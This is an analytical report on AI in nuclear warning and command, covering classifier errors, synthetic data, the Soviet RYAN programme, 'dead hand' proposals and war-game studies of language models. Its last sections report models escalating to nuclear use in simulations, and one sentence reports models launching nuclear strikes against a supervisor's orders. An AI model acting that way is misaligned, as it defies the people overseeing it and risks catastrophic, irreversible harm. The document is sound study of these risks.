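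Now suppose a conventional war begins. Jamming and strikes on communications cut contact on half of all days, even though there is no nuclear attack. Losing contact is now 1.8 times as likely under nuclear attack as without one (90 per cent divided by 50 per cent). Software that still uses the peacetime figure overstates the strength of the evidence by a factor of 50.

The effect on a leader's judgement could be large. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day of the war is 1 in 100. If contact fails, the peacetime figure raises that chance to about 48 per cent, whereas the correct wartime figure raises it to just under 2 per cent. Officers might have correctly adjusted the software to treat an attack as more likely in war, but that changes only the starting probability and leaves the mistaken factor of 90 in place.

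Tests on peacetime data would not reveal the problem. Over 1,000 peaceful days, contact would fail on about ten, as the software's model predicts, and its confidence scores would be well calibrated. The error would appear only once the war had started. Software that kept updating its estimate of how often contact fails could correct itself after ten days or so, having recorded about five losses of contact and no attack. But there is a 75 per cent chance that contact would fail at least once in the first two days, when the software would have little wartime data.

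The 90 per cent figure is weaker still, because there are no nuclear attacks to count. The peacetime figure can come from maintenance records, but the attack figure has to come from somebody's judgement or from a simulation with that judgement built in. If an attacker would cut contact only half the time, losing contact during the conventional war would be no evidence of a nuclear attack.

### How a classifier can be sure and wrong

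A classifier's score can be highest for the inputs that are least like its training data. Suppose a classifier uses only the brightness of a heat source. In its training data, most harmless sources were dimmer than 5 on some scale, most missiles were brighter than 5, and nothing exceeded 7. A standard method, logistic regression, fits a model in which each extra point of brightness multiplies the odds of a missile by the same amount. If that amount is 7.4 and the odds are even at a brightness of 5, the odds at 7 are about 55 to 1, a score of 98 per cent. The score is higher still for sources brighter than 7, although the training data contained none.

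Then sunlight reflected from a cloud produces a reading of 10. The model multiplies the odds by 7.4 five times and reaches about 22,000 to 1, or a score of 99.995 per cent. Its developers had no example near that brightness, so the score comes only from extending a curve that fitted dimmer objects.

Deep networks can fit more complicated curves, but a classifier with a fixed list of categories generally has the same weakness. If its scores for "missile", "aircraft" and "satellite" must add up to 100 per cent, an object of a fourth kind may still get a high score for one of them. Developers can add a "none of these" category, but they then have to find examples for it, which is difficult because the worrying objects are those nobody has thought of.

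McDonnell and colleagues give an example from missile guidance. Developers might train a missile's software on the enemy's peacetime defences and on the defences they expect in wartime. If the enemy's real wartime systems and tactics match neither, the software might not recognise the difference or be able to adapt, and the defences could stop the missile. An enemy has good reason to keep its best tactics out of sight until a war, so more peacetime observation may not close this gap. (Simpler records can also mislead, such as target intelligence that is out of date.)

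Their other example is software that advises leaders. It might learn that a massive cyberattack could justify a nuclear response. But in a major war with thousands of casualties on both sides, an enemy that launches a cyberattack instead of bombing something may be starting to de-escalate. Software trained on peacetime data could miss this and wrongly recommend nuclear use.

That example does not specify how the software would learn which responses are justified. No state has answered a cyberattack with a nuclear weapon, so the software could not learn to link the two from records of what states have done. People would have to supply the link, for instance by labelling imagined cyberattacks with the responses they consider appropriate. They could also label wartime cyberattacks as less alarming, but only if they thought to do so, and gaps in the data would therefore partly reflect what they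 failed to foresee.

### The moonrise of October 1960

Rule-based software also depends on its designers' foresight. On 5 October 1960, the new American missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up what looked like a massive Soviet attack. Its signals had bounced off the moon, which was rising over Norway.

A radar calculates an object's distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. Engineers had designed the Thule radar for objects a few thousand kilometres away, whose echoes return within a few hundredths of a second. Echoes from the moon took about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar had sent out many more pulses. The computer matched the late echoes to recent pulses, so the moon looked like a group of objects within missile range. Accounts of the alarm usually say that it reached the highest level, which stood for 99.9 per cent certainty of an attack. Officers had reason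 to doubt it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

The computer had followed its rules correctly, but the designers had not provided for lunar radar echoes, even though the US Army had bounced radar signals off the moon in 1946. Once engineers understood the cause, they could change the system to reject such echoes.

A modern classifier might have avoided the false alarm that the moon set off. The moon rises almost every day, so a few months of the radar's readings would have included many harmless lunar echoes. But the classifier could not learn from any amount of peacetime data what the radar picks up while an enemy is jamming it and bombing its communications. Machine learning therefore helps much more with ordinary events that designers forget than with events that occur only in war.

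### Test flights and simulated launches

Test flights are the best source of real examples, because the sensors detect heat from a real rocket through the real atmosphere. But countries usually fire only one or a few missiles at a time, along familiar routes, while nobody is attacking the sensors. The resulting data can't show what a large attack would look like, for example 200 missiles in flight when half the ground stations have stopped transmitting.

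Conventional wars provide some of the missing data. Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles in its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, according to AI Frontiers, so sensors covering the region presumably recorded many real launches in wartime conditions. But those weapons were conventional, and most would have flown much shorter distances than an intercontinental missile.

Developers can also simulate launches, choosing the number of missiles, the weather and the damage to the sensors. Simulation is one way of making synthetic data, meaning artificial examples that stand in for real ones. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well a nuclear warning system trained on such data performs on real data, but studies of other military sensors give some idea of how much performance drops.

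Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, trained software to find small drones in pictures from heat-sensing cameras. They used an image generator to produce backgrounds that looked like heat images, placed three-dimensional drone models in front of them and added noise, which gave them 20,000 labelled pictures. They then tested several detectors on 3,000 real images. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a detector for finding the drones, ignoring other things and drawing its boxes tightly around the targets. These are the results for the largest version of their best detector:

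| Training images | Strict score | Score with looser boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 synthetic | 0.463 | 0.880 |
| 100 real | 0.698 | 0.972 |
| 20,000 synthetic, then 100 real | 0.713 | 0.976 |

Detectors trained on a hundred real images performed better than those trained on 20,000 synthetic ones. The shortfall looks smaller in the second column because much of it came from badly placed boxes rather than missed drones. All the detectors had already been trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, so they were not learning from the hundred real images alone. The small gain from combining both kinds of data could be due to chance, since Liiv and colleagues did not repeat the training runs.

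The synthetic drone images differed measurably from real ones. Real drones heat up unevenly, while the simulated ones glowed almost uniformly. Real cameras also adjust their contrast to the scene, and each manufacturer does this differently, so even the collections of real images differed noticeably from one another. Replacing a warning satellite's sensor could similarly cause a distribution shift, even if the enemy's behavior stayed the same.

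A radar study had a more encouraging result. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) trained software to tell ten types of military vehicle apart, using only simulated radar images made with vehicle models from the internet. The software correctly identified 86 to 87 per cent of the vehicles in real radar images.

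The developers also tested leaving out of the simulation the radar waves that bounce between a vehicle and the ground before returning to the antenna. Without these reflections in the training images, accuracy on real images fell to about 78 per cent, some 8.5 points below the best result. Simulating perfectly flat ground recovered only 1.5 points of the loss. Varying the roughness of the ground from image to image brought accuracy back to about 87 per cent, and the developers didn't need to know what the real ground was like.

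That method is also useful for nuclear warning. If developers don't know how badly an enemy would jam the sensors, they can simulate many levels of jamming instead of choosing one. In the invented case of lost contact, software trained on wars as well as peace would at least not treat every loss of contact as 90 times more likely under attack. But the method helps only with the conditions that developers think to vary. The radar team could tell that ground reflections mattered because it had 3,203 real images for comparison. Nobody has a comparable set of real data on nuclear attacks to show what a simulation lacks.

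Comparing simulators gives a partial check. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) fed the same vehicle models into two radar simulators and trained the same kind of software on each set of images. Accuracy on real images was 80.6 per cent with one simulator and 86.4 per cent with the other, although both rest on similar physical approximations. Training on both sets together raised accuracy to 87.9 per cent. The team reports similar results in a test with other vehicles and another radar, where it had not seen the real images in advance. It also cites another group's method, which reached almost 95 per cent on a different public dataset but only 66 per cent in a slightly less favourable setting.

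If two simulators disagree, at least one must be wrong about something that matters, but they may agree only because they share an assumption. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov expected any American attack to involve hundreds of missiles. Software trained on simulations written by people with the same belief would have learned to treat five missiles as a false alarm, and every simulator built on that belief would have supported the same conclusion.

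### War games and unfamiliar inputs

War games can supply something that sensor simulations lack, which is a record of people making choices under pressure. Planners can run the same crisis many times with small changes, and they can include events that have never happened. But the record shows what the players did in a game, knowing that nobody would die. If American officers play the Russian leadership, software that learns from their moves learns what American officers think Russian leaders would do. That may be the best guess available. It remains a guess, and running the game 1,000 times makes it look more like data than it is. (The text from which language models learn has related problems.)

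Another approach is to accept that the training data will have gaps and build software that detects inputs unlike that data. The software measures how far each new input lies from the training examples. If the distance exceeds a limit set by the developers, the system withholds its answer or warns the operator. In the brightness example, a reading of 10 would trigger a warning because nothing in training exceeded 7. This could prevent the system from giving a confident but wrong answer when a sensor is faulty or a rocket is of an unknown type.

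Flagging unfamiliar inputs would not help with the loss of contact. Contact also fails now and then in peacetime, so a single loss looks familiar to the software. In wartime the circumstances are different, but the software could detect that only if its inputs included information about the war. With that information, it might flag almost everything as unfamiliar from the first day of the war. Those warnings would be accurate, but they would leave the officers without the software's help when they were shortest of time.

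Distance from the training data is also an imperfect guide to error. When Liiv and colleagues added ordinary colour photographs of birds to their synthetic images, the measured distance between objects in the training set and those in real heat images rose from about 160 to 302. Yet the same detector's strict score improved from 0.463 to 0.522, possibly because the birds helped it learn to tell drones from other flying things. This result concerns whole collections of images, not single alarms, but it suggests that developers should test a distance limit against actual mistakes before anyone relies on it.

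### Can AI adapt to something new?

At the 2025 debate, Scharre objected to more than the lack of data. He expected an AI system to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis because "humans can flexibly respond to novel conditions, and AI can't." He was especially worried that people would come to trust a warning system that performed well in peacetime, and that it would then fail in conditions it had never met, as happens in the lost-contact example.

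His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, argued that software that identifies objects and calculates flight paths faster would give the president more time to think. Test flights and everyday tracking provide real data for much of that work, so her case for using AI to track missiles is compatible with Scharre's warning about using it to interpret a crisis.

Later results count against the claim that AI can't respond to novelty. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for OpenAI's newest model on a semi-private set of these games.

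The model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it had written. With OpenAI's tools for preserving its reasoning and condensing long conversations, it scored 99.9 per cent and needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 per cent of the levels.

The model did not need prior training on those particular games. It turned each one into a compact set of rules and symbols and used them to plan, which is a fair example of responding flexibly to new conditions. Scharre's sentence is therefore out of date as a general statement about AI. It still describes a narrow classifier quite well, because such software assigns readings to fixed categories and cannot work out that the rules have changed.

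The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A low score may therefore reflect a poor memory set-up more than an inability to adapt. Nor does a high score guarantee that a military system would do as well if it stores and passes on information differently.

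ARC Prize says that the games have a narrow scope, fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. For nuclear warning, the most important difference may be that a player can make a move, see what changes and revise its idea of the rules, whereas a president can't launch a missile to find out how the adversary responds. The games also have no opponent who studies the player and plants false clues, and a player that fails one game in a hundred still gets an excellent score.

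A model that can reason about unfamiliar situations might nevertheless reduce the need for crisis data. If it were told that a conventional war had begun, it could work out that jamming cuts communications and that a loss of contact is therefore weaker evidence of a nuclear attack, but it would still have to estimate how much weaker. Suppose it guessed that the war would cut contact on 10 per cent of days when the true figure was 50 per cent. It would then treat a loss of contact as nine times as likely under nuclear attack as without one, when the correct ratio was 1.8. An estimate of nine is far better than 90 but still five times too high.

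## Which nuclear tasks suit AI, and which do not?

AI software can work as its developers intended, on data like those it learned from, and still be unsuited to its task. McDonnell and colleagues call this poor alignment between AI tools and tasks, and say it occurs when a task is too complex or nobody can put it into a form that AI can solve. They consider highly structured tasks such as image recognition a perfect fit, but their discussion of poor alignment includes no nuclear example and no test for recognising a poor fit.

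AI researchers mostly use "alignment" to describe whether a system pursues the goals and values people want it to pursue, rather than whether it suits its task. The two problems can occur separately. A spreadsheet, for example, has no goals, but it would still be the wrong tool for predicting when a rival leader will start a war.

### What makes a task suitable?

AI suits a task better when people can say exactly what a right answer looks like, because developers need right answers to train and test the software. It helps to have many past examples, and to find out quickly whether each new answer was right, so that people catch errors while they can still correct them. Mistakes should also be reversible and do little harm, since every system makes some.

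The table applies these criteria to six nuclear tasks. The ratings are rough and assume that the software informs people but takes no action itself.

| Task | Clear output? | Past examples | Feedback | Cost of a mistake | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitoring | Yes: unusual activity | Many | Hours or days | Usually a wasted check | Good |
| Maintenance | Yes: a part likely to fail | Many for common parts | Weeks or months | Usually a needless repair | Good |
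| Missile-track classification | Yes: missile or not | Thousands of tracks | Minutes | Low if people can check | Good |
| Strike planning | Only if planners state the whole goal | Mostly simulations | Simulated | Correctable until launch | Mixed |
| Strategic warning | Partly | A few crises | Slow and ambiguous | Very high | Poor |
| Advice on nuclear use | No agreed right answer | None comparable | None before the decision | Irreversible | Very poor |

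Network monitoring rates well only if the software is limited to raising alerts. McDonnell and colleagues also imagine tools that would respond to the loss of military satellites by finding commercial or allied ones and connecting to them. A tool with that freedom could mistakenly connect the nuclear command system to a compromised satellite during a crisis, with serious consequences.

Feedback on strategic warning is poor even if developers wait for it. Suppose software warns that an adversary is preparing to strike, the government puts its bombers on alert, and no attack comes. The warning may have been false, or the alert may have deterred a real attack. Nobody can confidently label the case a success or a failure, so it is of little use for training the software.

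A poor rating for a whole task doesn't rule out AI for parts of it. During the Cuban missile crisis, according to McDonnell and colleagues, at least 36 hours passed between a spy plane's flight over the missile sites and the warning to senior officials, because analysts had to receive, process and interpret the film. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) gives another example from the same crisis. American intelligence had a photograph of the Soviet cargo ship Aleksandrovsk loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and another of it unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not put the evidence together until January 1963, after the crisis had ended. Software could have matched the ship in the two photographs, and an analyst could have checked the match in minutes. Software would have been much less suited to working out what the Soviet leaders meant to do with the warheads.

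### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) offers a way to divide such tasks by distinguishing prediction from judgement. Prediction, in their sense, means using data to infer something unknown about the present or the future. Judgement means working out which action best serves one's goals and values. Georgia Tech's summary of the article lists data, prediction, judgement and action as the four components of a decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that by making statistical prediction cheaper, machine learning makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, although both may be lacking in war.

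Deciding whether a missile launch is an attack involves several questions, and some suit prediction better than others. There are thousands of examples from which to learn to predict whether a heat source is a missile. Predicting where the missile will land is mostly a matter of physics. Whether it carries a nuclear warhead is harder to predict, because the sensors that track its flight cannot show what is inside it. Whether somebody launched it as an attack, rather than by accident or as a test, depends on the intentions of people in another country.

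That last question still technically calls for prediction, because there is a fact about what the other side intends, even if no sensor records it. But AI lacks past attacks to learn from, so not every prediction task suits it.

Judgement enters when a leader has to decide how sure to be before acting. Suppose p is the chance that the attack is real, W is the harm done by wrongly waiting, and F is the harm done by wrongly retaliating. If those are the only two choices, acting has the lower expected harm when

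p × W > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F ÷ (F + W).

A leader who considers a mistaken retaliation nine times as bad as a mistaken delay should therefore retaliate only if the chance of a real attack is above 90 per cent. A leader who considers the two mistakes equally bad would retaliate at anything over 50 per cent. If they agreed on the evidence and both put the chance at 70 per cent, they would still give opposite orders, and more sensor data could not settle which of them had weighed the harms correctly.

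Software can apply such a weighting, but a person has to supply or at least approve it. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that developers could train decision-support software to avoid escalation. They cite the Cuban missile crisis, when, by their account, two officials held out against advisers whose recommendations would have led to nuclear war. Officials in a future crisis might not resist such advice, so McDonnell and colleagues see value in "letting an AI put a proverbial thumb on the scale". This could well be useful, but somebody would have to decide how strongly to bias the software against escalation, and a government that feared surrender more than war might choose differently.

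Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, reaches a similar conclusion about strategic warning. He expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasting, but not to prevent strategic surprise, partly because adequate data are often unavailable and adversaries can plant false data.

### How the Soviet Union tried to score the danger of attack

The Soviet Union once tried to reduce strategic warning to lists and numbers. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), its intelligence services went on alert in 1981 to watch for American preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The new collection programme was called RYAN, an acronym for the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". RYAN predates modern machine learning, so it is better evidence of how difficult the task is than of what today's software could do.

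*Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists political, military, intelligence, civil-defence and economic signs that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, told its officers abroad to look for. Some would be alarming in almost any circumstances, including the removal of nuclear weapons from storage or the hurried departure of missile submarines. Others are much weaker, such as an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House, officials working on Sundays or leaving a reception early, and former presidents arriving in Washington.

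The full catalogue had 292 indicators, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German intelligence documents with commentary. With so many, at least one would nearly always be present for innocent reasons. For example, if each indicator had a 1-in-100 chance of appearing innocently on a given day, independently of the others, about three would appear on an average day, and at least one would appear on 95 per cent of days.

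The indicators would not have been independent. A crisis in the Middle East could fill the White House car park, keep officials at work on a Sunday and make them cancel trips. Suppose each of six such signs was thought to be three times as likely before an attack as at other times. An analyst who treated the signs as independent would multiply the odds of an attack by 3⁶, or 729. If all six resulted only from the government being busy, they would justify multiplying the odds by only about three.

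The KGB also had a computer model. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review for the American president declassified in 2015, describes a program with 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly represented the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied classified figures on the Soviet economy.

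The program produced a single score for Soviet power, on a scale that fixed American power at 100. The model's experts considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60 and preferred 70 for a comfortable margin. By 1984, the score had fallen to 45. Below the critical threshold of 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

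It is unclear how closely the model and the watch list were connected. Schaefer and colleagues say the KGB wanted computer analysis because the programme collected so much information. But the board describes a model of national power and doesn't say that the score included anything like cars at the White House.

The score had an obvious weakness as a measure of American intentions, because it could change while those intentions stayed the same. If American power had grown by 13 per cent in an economic boom and Soviet power had not grown at all, the score would have dropped from 45 to just under 40. The KGB's analysts treated relative strength as a warning of attack because they assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. But the United States had a large nuclear advantage in the 1950s and did not attack.

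The score may still have been a fair measure of strength. The board thought an accurate model would have shown that Soviet forces were highly vulnerable to a surprise attack, after which they could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. Better data or a faster computer would have improved the estimate of Soviet weakness without showing whether anyone in Washington planned to exploit it.

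### How RYAN fed the fear it measured

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described a vicious circle. Moscow required its officers to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Their reports then alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. An increase in reports could therefore reflect how many people were looking for signs of war as much as any change in the United States.

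The watch list could also have picked up American reactions to Soviet behaviour. It included cancelled military leave, tighter security at bases and public statements about growing Soviet aggressiveness. If the Soviet Union put its forces on alert because it feared an attack, American commanders might sensibly take precautions, and RYAN would count those precautions as further evidence that an attack was coming.

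Some of the people running the programme recognised its faults. In August 1984, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East German spy chief Markus Wolf about "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators. Wolf wrote that they needed constant assessments of whether developments amounted to a crisis. Yet the monthly reports continued until April 1989, long after relations with the United States had improved.

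Historians still disagree about how dangerous all this was, especially Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the Soviet Union responded with measures previously seen only in real crises, including a heightened alert for its air forces in Germany and Poland. Some historians call the episode the most dangerous of the Cold War after the Cuban crisis, while others see it as much less dramatic. In 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board later judged that the evidence had never justified such a confident conclusion.

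Schaefer and colleagues reproduce no RYAN report from November 1983, though one might have helped settle the matter. Their East German documents come mostly from later years, and East Germany began systematic collection only in 1985. Schaefer and Jones also disagree about the programme's quality. Schaefer thinks many of the documents read like overbearing bureaucratic exercises, whereas Jones finds the full catalogue more rational than earlier accounts suggested. For instance, it had led watchers to the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war.

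Nobody knows how much the computer's score influenced the Soviet leaders, either. The board called the model's effect on the Politburo's thinking unclear. It suspected that the score appealed to the leaders because most had trained as engineers, but found no evidence that it was part of any military plan.

The board's advice to American analysts would also have helped their Soviet counterparts. It recommended setting out several explanations for an adversary's behaviour and rating each one separately for how probable it was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. This separates prediction from the harms a leader has to weigh. The RYAN score combined everything in one number, so a leader who saw it fall to 45 could not tell whether a new American missile or a bad Soviet harvest had caused the drop.

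### When software does what it was told

KGB officers who sent alarming reports were doing what Moscow had asked, although Moscow presumably wanted to know whether an attack was really coming. Software with a badly stated objective can likewise meet that objective without doing what its designers wanted.

McDonnell and colleagues imagine a planner who tells an AI system to maximise the chance of destroying one target. The system proposes a strike that would destroy it, but the strike would also raise a cloud of dust and fallout that would cause strikes on nearby targets to fail.

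A hypothetical example shows how the error arises. Suppose one plan has a 95 per cent chance of destroying target A but reduces the chance of destroying neighbouring target B from 80 to 40 per cent. Another plan has an 85 per cent chance of destroying A and leaves the chance for B at 80 per cent. The first plan would destroy an average of 1.35 targets, and the second 1.65. If the planner's instruction mentions only A, the software will choose the first plan without making any error in its calculation.

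The planner could fix this by adding target B to the instruction. The software might then choose a plan that sends fallout over an allied city, because the instruction didn't rule that out. An experienced human planner would probably fill in such gaps. A modern language model might fill in many of them too, but the planner would need to check which ones.

Even a well-chosen objective can have unwanted effects. McDonnell and colleagues point out that AI could help planners use smaller explosions at greater heights, which would reduce fallout and civilian deaths. Leaders might then be more willing to use nuclear weapons.

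In their other example, a leader asks an AI system whether there is "evidence to suggest that an enemy nuclear attack was likely". The system takes "likely" to mean more than 50 per cent, estimates the chance at, say, 55 per cent, and answers yes. The leader, however, takes "likely" to mean about 90 per cent. A leader who would retaliate only above 90 per cent could therefore launch because of the misunderstanding.

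The wording has other faults. Some evidence nearly always suggests an attack, as RYAN demonstrated, and the question doesn't say whether it means an attack today or within a year. The leader would do better to ask for the probability of an attack in the next 24 hours, along with the main evidence against it. This would make clear what is being estimated, though it would not make the estimate more accurate.

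McDonnell and colleagues classify these two cases as unskilled use of AI rather than poor task fit. The distinction matters because training can teach people to write better instructions, but it can't help much if nobody can say in advance what a good answer would be.

### The dispute over automated retaliation

The most extreme proposal would have software order a nuclear strike. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States may need an AI-based system that detects an attack, selects a response the president has approved in advance, and directs the forces to carry it out. Their reason was that the time available to decide is shrinking. They quoted an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and worried that stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed them.

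They presented this as one of several options. The others were forces better able to survive a first strike, pre-emptive attack after strategic warning, and weapons that would put adversaries under the same time pressure. They also recognised that training would be difficult, because a program can master the board game Go by playing it over and over, but "in nuclear conflict there is no iterative learning process".

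O'Brien disputed both the problem and the solution. Russia's Avangard, a warhead that glides towards its target, is slower over long distances than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it would give leaders more warning. Cruise missiles launched from submarines near the American coast had threatened Washington for decades. Missile submarines at sea could still retaliate after a surprise attack. His reply deals less fully with hypersonic cruise missiles, the source of the six-minute figure, although Lowther and McGiffin described those weapons as still in development.

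O'Brien objected to the software because its data might be false or incomplete. Before a crisis, an adversary has every reason to feed false information to American sensors, and during a war it may destroy the sensors and the links that carry their reports. In Go, by contrast, both players can see exactly where every piece is. O'Brien saw no sign that a computer would cope with missing and misleading information better than people, and thought it might do far worse. He did want AI to sort intelligence and help leaders decide, but with the leaders still making the decision. To protect their ability to give orders, he preferred measures such as mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight.

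Five years after their first proposal, Lowther and McGiffin gave a more detailed one in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. In peacetime, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only remind the president of the chosen response that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on during a crisis, it would carry out that response. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and any disagreement would bring in a human.

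This answers part of the objection, because the president would judge which response suits which attack. But the president would have to do so in advance, for imagined attacks. The system would still have to determine from damaged and possibly false data that an attack was under way, and then find the closest match among the president's scenarios. Programmers would have to decide what counts as "closest", which is also partly a judgement. If damaged sensors caused the algorithms to disagree, the decision would return to people who had even less time than before.

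The main precedent is the Soviet system Perimetr, also known as Dead Hand, but accounts differ on whether it left the final decision to a person. Lowther and McGiffin describe a system that, if it lost contact with the leadership, would launch missiles that transmit launch authorisation to the nuclear forces. According to another War on the Rocks article, it would instead have passed the authority to a lower-level official.

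Automated retaliation does very badly on the criteria for task fit. There are no real examples to learn from, feedback would come only after a launch, and a mistake would be irreversible. Supporters can reply that failing to retaliate is also a grave error, and that a credible threat of automatic retaliation might prevent the attack. That argument is strongest for a country with no other way to strike back, so it is weaker for one with missile submarines at sea.

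### Is AI still "narrow and brittle"?

In 2023, McDonnell and colleagues called AI systems "intrinsically narrow and brittle", meaning that each handled a limited kind of task and could fail if conditions changed. They added in a footnote that this problem might become less relevant if researchers succeeded in their efforts to build more flexible systems. Researchers have since largely succeeded, and the same general model can now summarise intelligence reports, write software and draft a plan. "Narrow" therefore mainly fits specialised tools such as a missile-track classifier.

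A planner in 2026 therefore learns more from asking how often a general model succeeds at a task than whether it can do it, because the model will attempt nearly anything. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

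A 50 per cent success rate can be useful in programming, where a person can run the code, see that it fails and try again. In nuclear operations, even 80 per cent would often be too low. If an assessment depends on ten tasks that fail independently, and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, all ten will succeed only about 11 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, that falls to about once in a thousand attempts. For all ten to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent.

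Measuring a success rate also requires a way to check the answers. Code, missile tracks and predictions of which pump will fail next month can all be checked. Judgements about an adversary's intentions are much harder to check, and advice on whether to use nuclear weapons can't be checked against anything, although researchers can observe what models recommend in war games.

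## What do language models do in simulated nuclear crises?

Since 2024, researchers have put dozens of language models in simulated nuclear crises and recorded the models' choices. In one study, nearly every game reached the level of nuclear use, while in another the models almost never chose it. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers set up the tests.

### How the experiments work

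A researcher writes a scenario, such as a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, and tells the model which leader it is playing or advising. The model usually gets a menu of actions that runs from diplomatic protest to nuclear attack, picks one and writes down its reasons. Some tests end there, but in a war game, software works out the consequences of the moves and reports them to the players, who then choose their next moves.

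Researchers often score models' actions by severity so that they can compare games. For example, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) assigns 80 points to a full-scale conventional assault, 450 to a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, and 1,000 to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The researcher chose these values, and they don't establish that the tactical strike is exactly 5.6 times as severe as the assault. Counting how often a model reached a given level of severity is therefore more reliable than averaging its scores.

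A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers and researchers have to repeat their tests. A model that never launches in 30 runs could still have a true launch rate of almost 10 per cent.

The percentage of games that include nuclear use can be much higher than the percentage of decisions that do. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If players used a nuclear weapon in 2 per cent of their decisions, each independent of the others, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use.

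### The first studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a "base" version of GPT-4. The base version had learned from text but had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful answers. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries in an invented world for 14 turns. It chose from 27 actions, including trade agreements, messages, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes.

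All five models escalated early on, although they chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones. Most also made rare, sudden jumps to violent or nuclear action that followed no reliable pattern. The base version of GPT-4 chose the most severe actions much more often than the others.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people, which most later studies have not done. More than 100 national-security experts played through a crisis between the United States and China, and models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated teams in the same game. Each team made two moves, with 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The simulated teams and the experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. The simulated teams' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked for a discussion among the players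 or only for the team's decision. Payne later summarised the study as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people, which is a strong reading given how often the two groups agreed.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. In the study's simulations, models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the problem.

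### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other. Each pair met six times, and each model played one game against itself. The models led two fictional powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta had 347 warheads but a much larger army.

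On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The menu listed 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, in words and without their scores.

The software then moved territory towards the player who had chosen the more severe action, by an amount that depended on the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game outright. The software also created accidents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe, and the opponent would not know that this was an accident.

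At least one player reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), and the level of threatening the enemy's cities in 76 per cent. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
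|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

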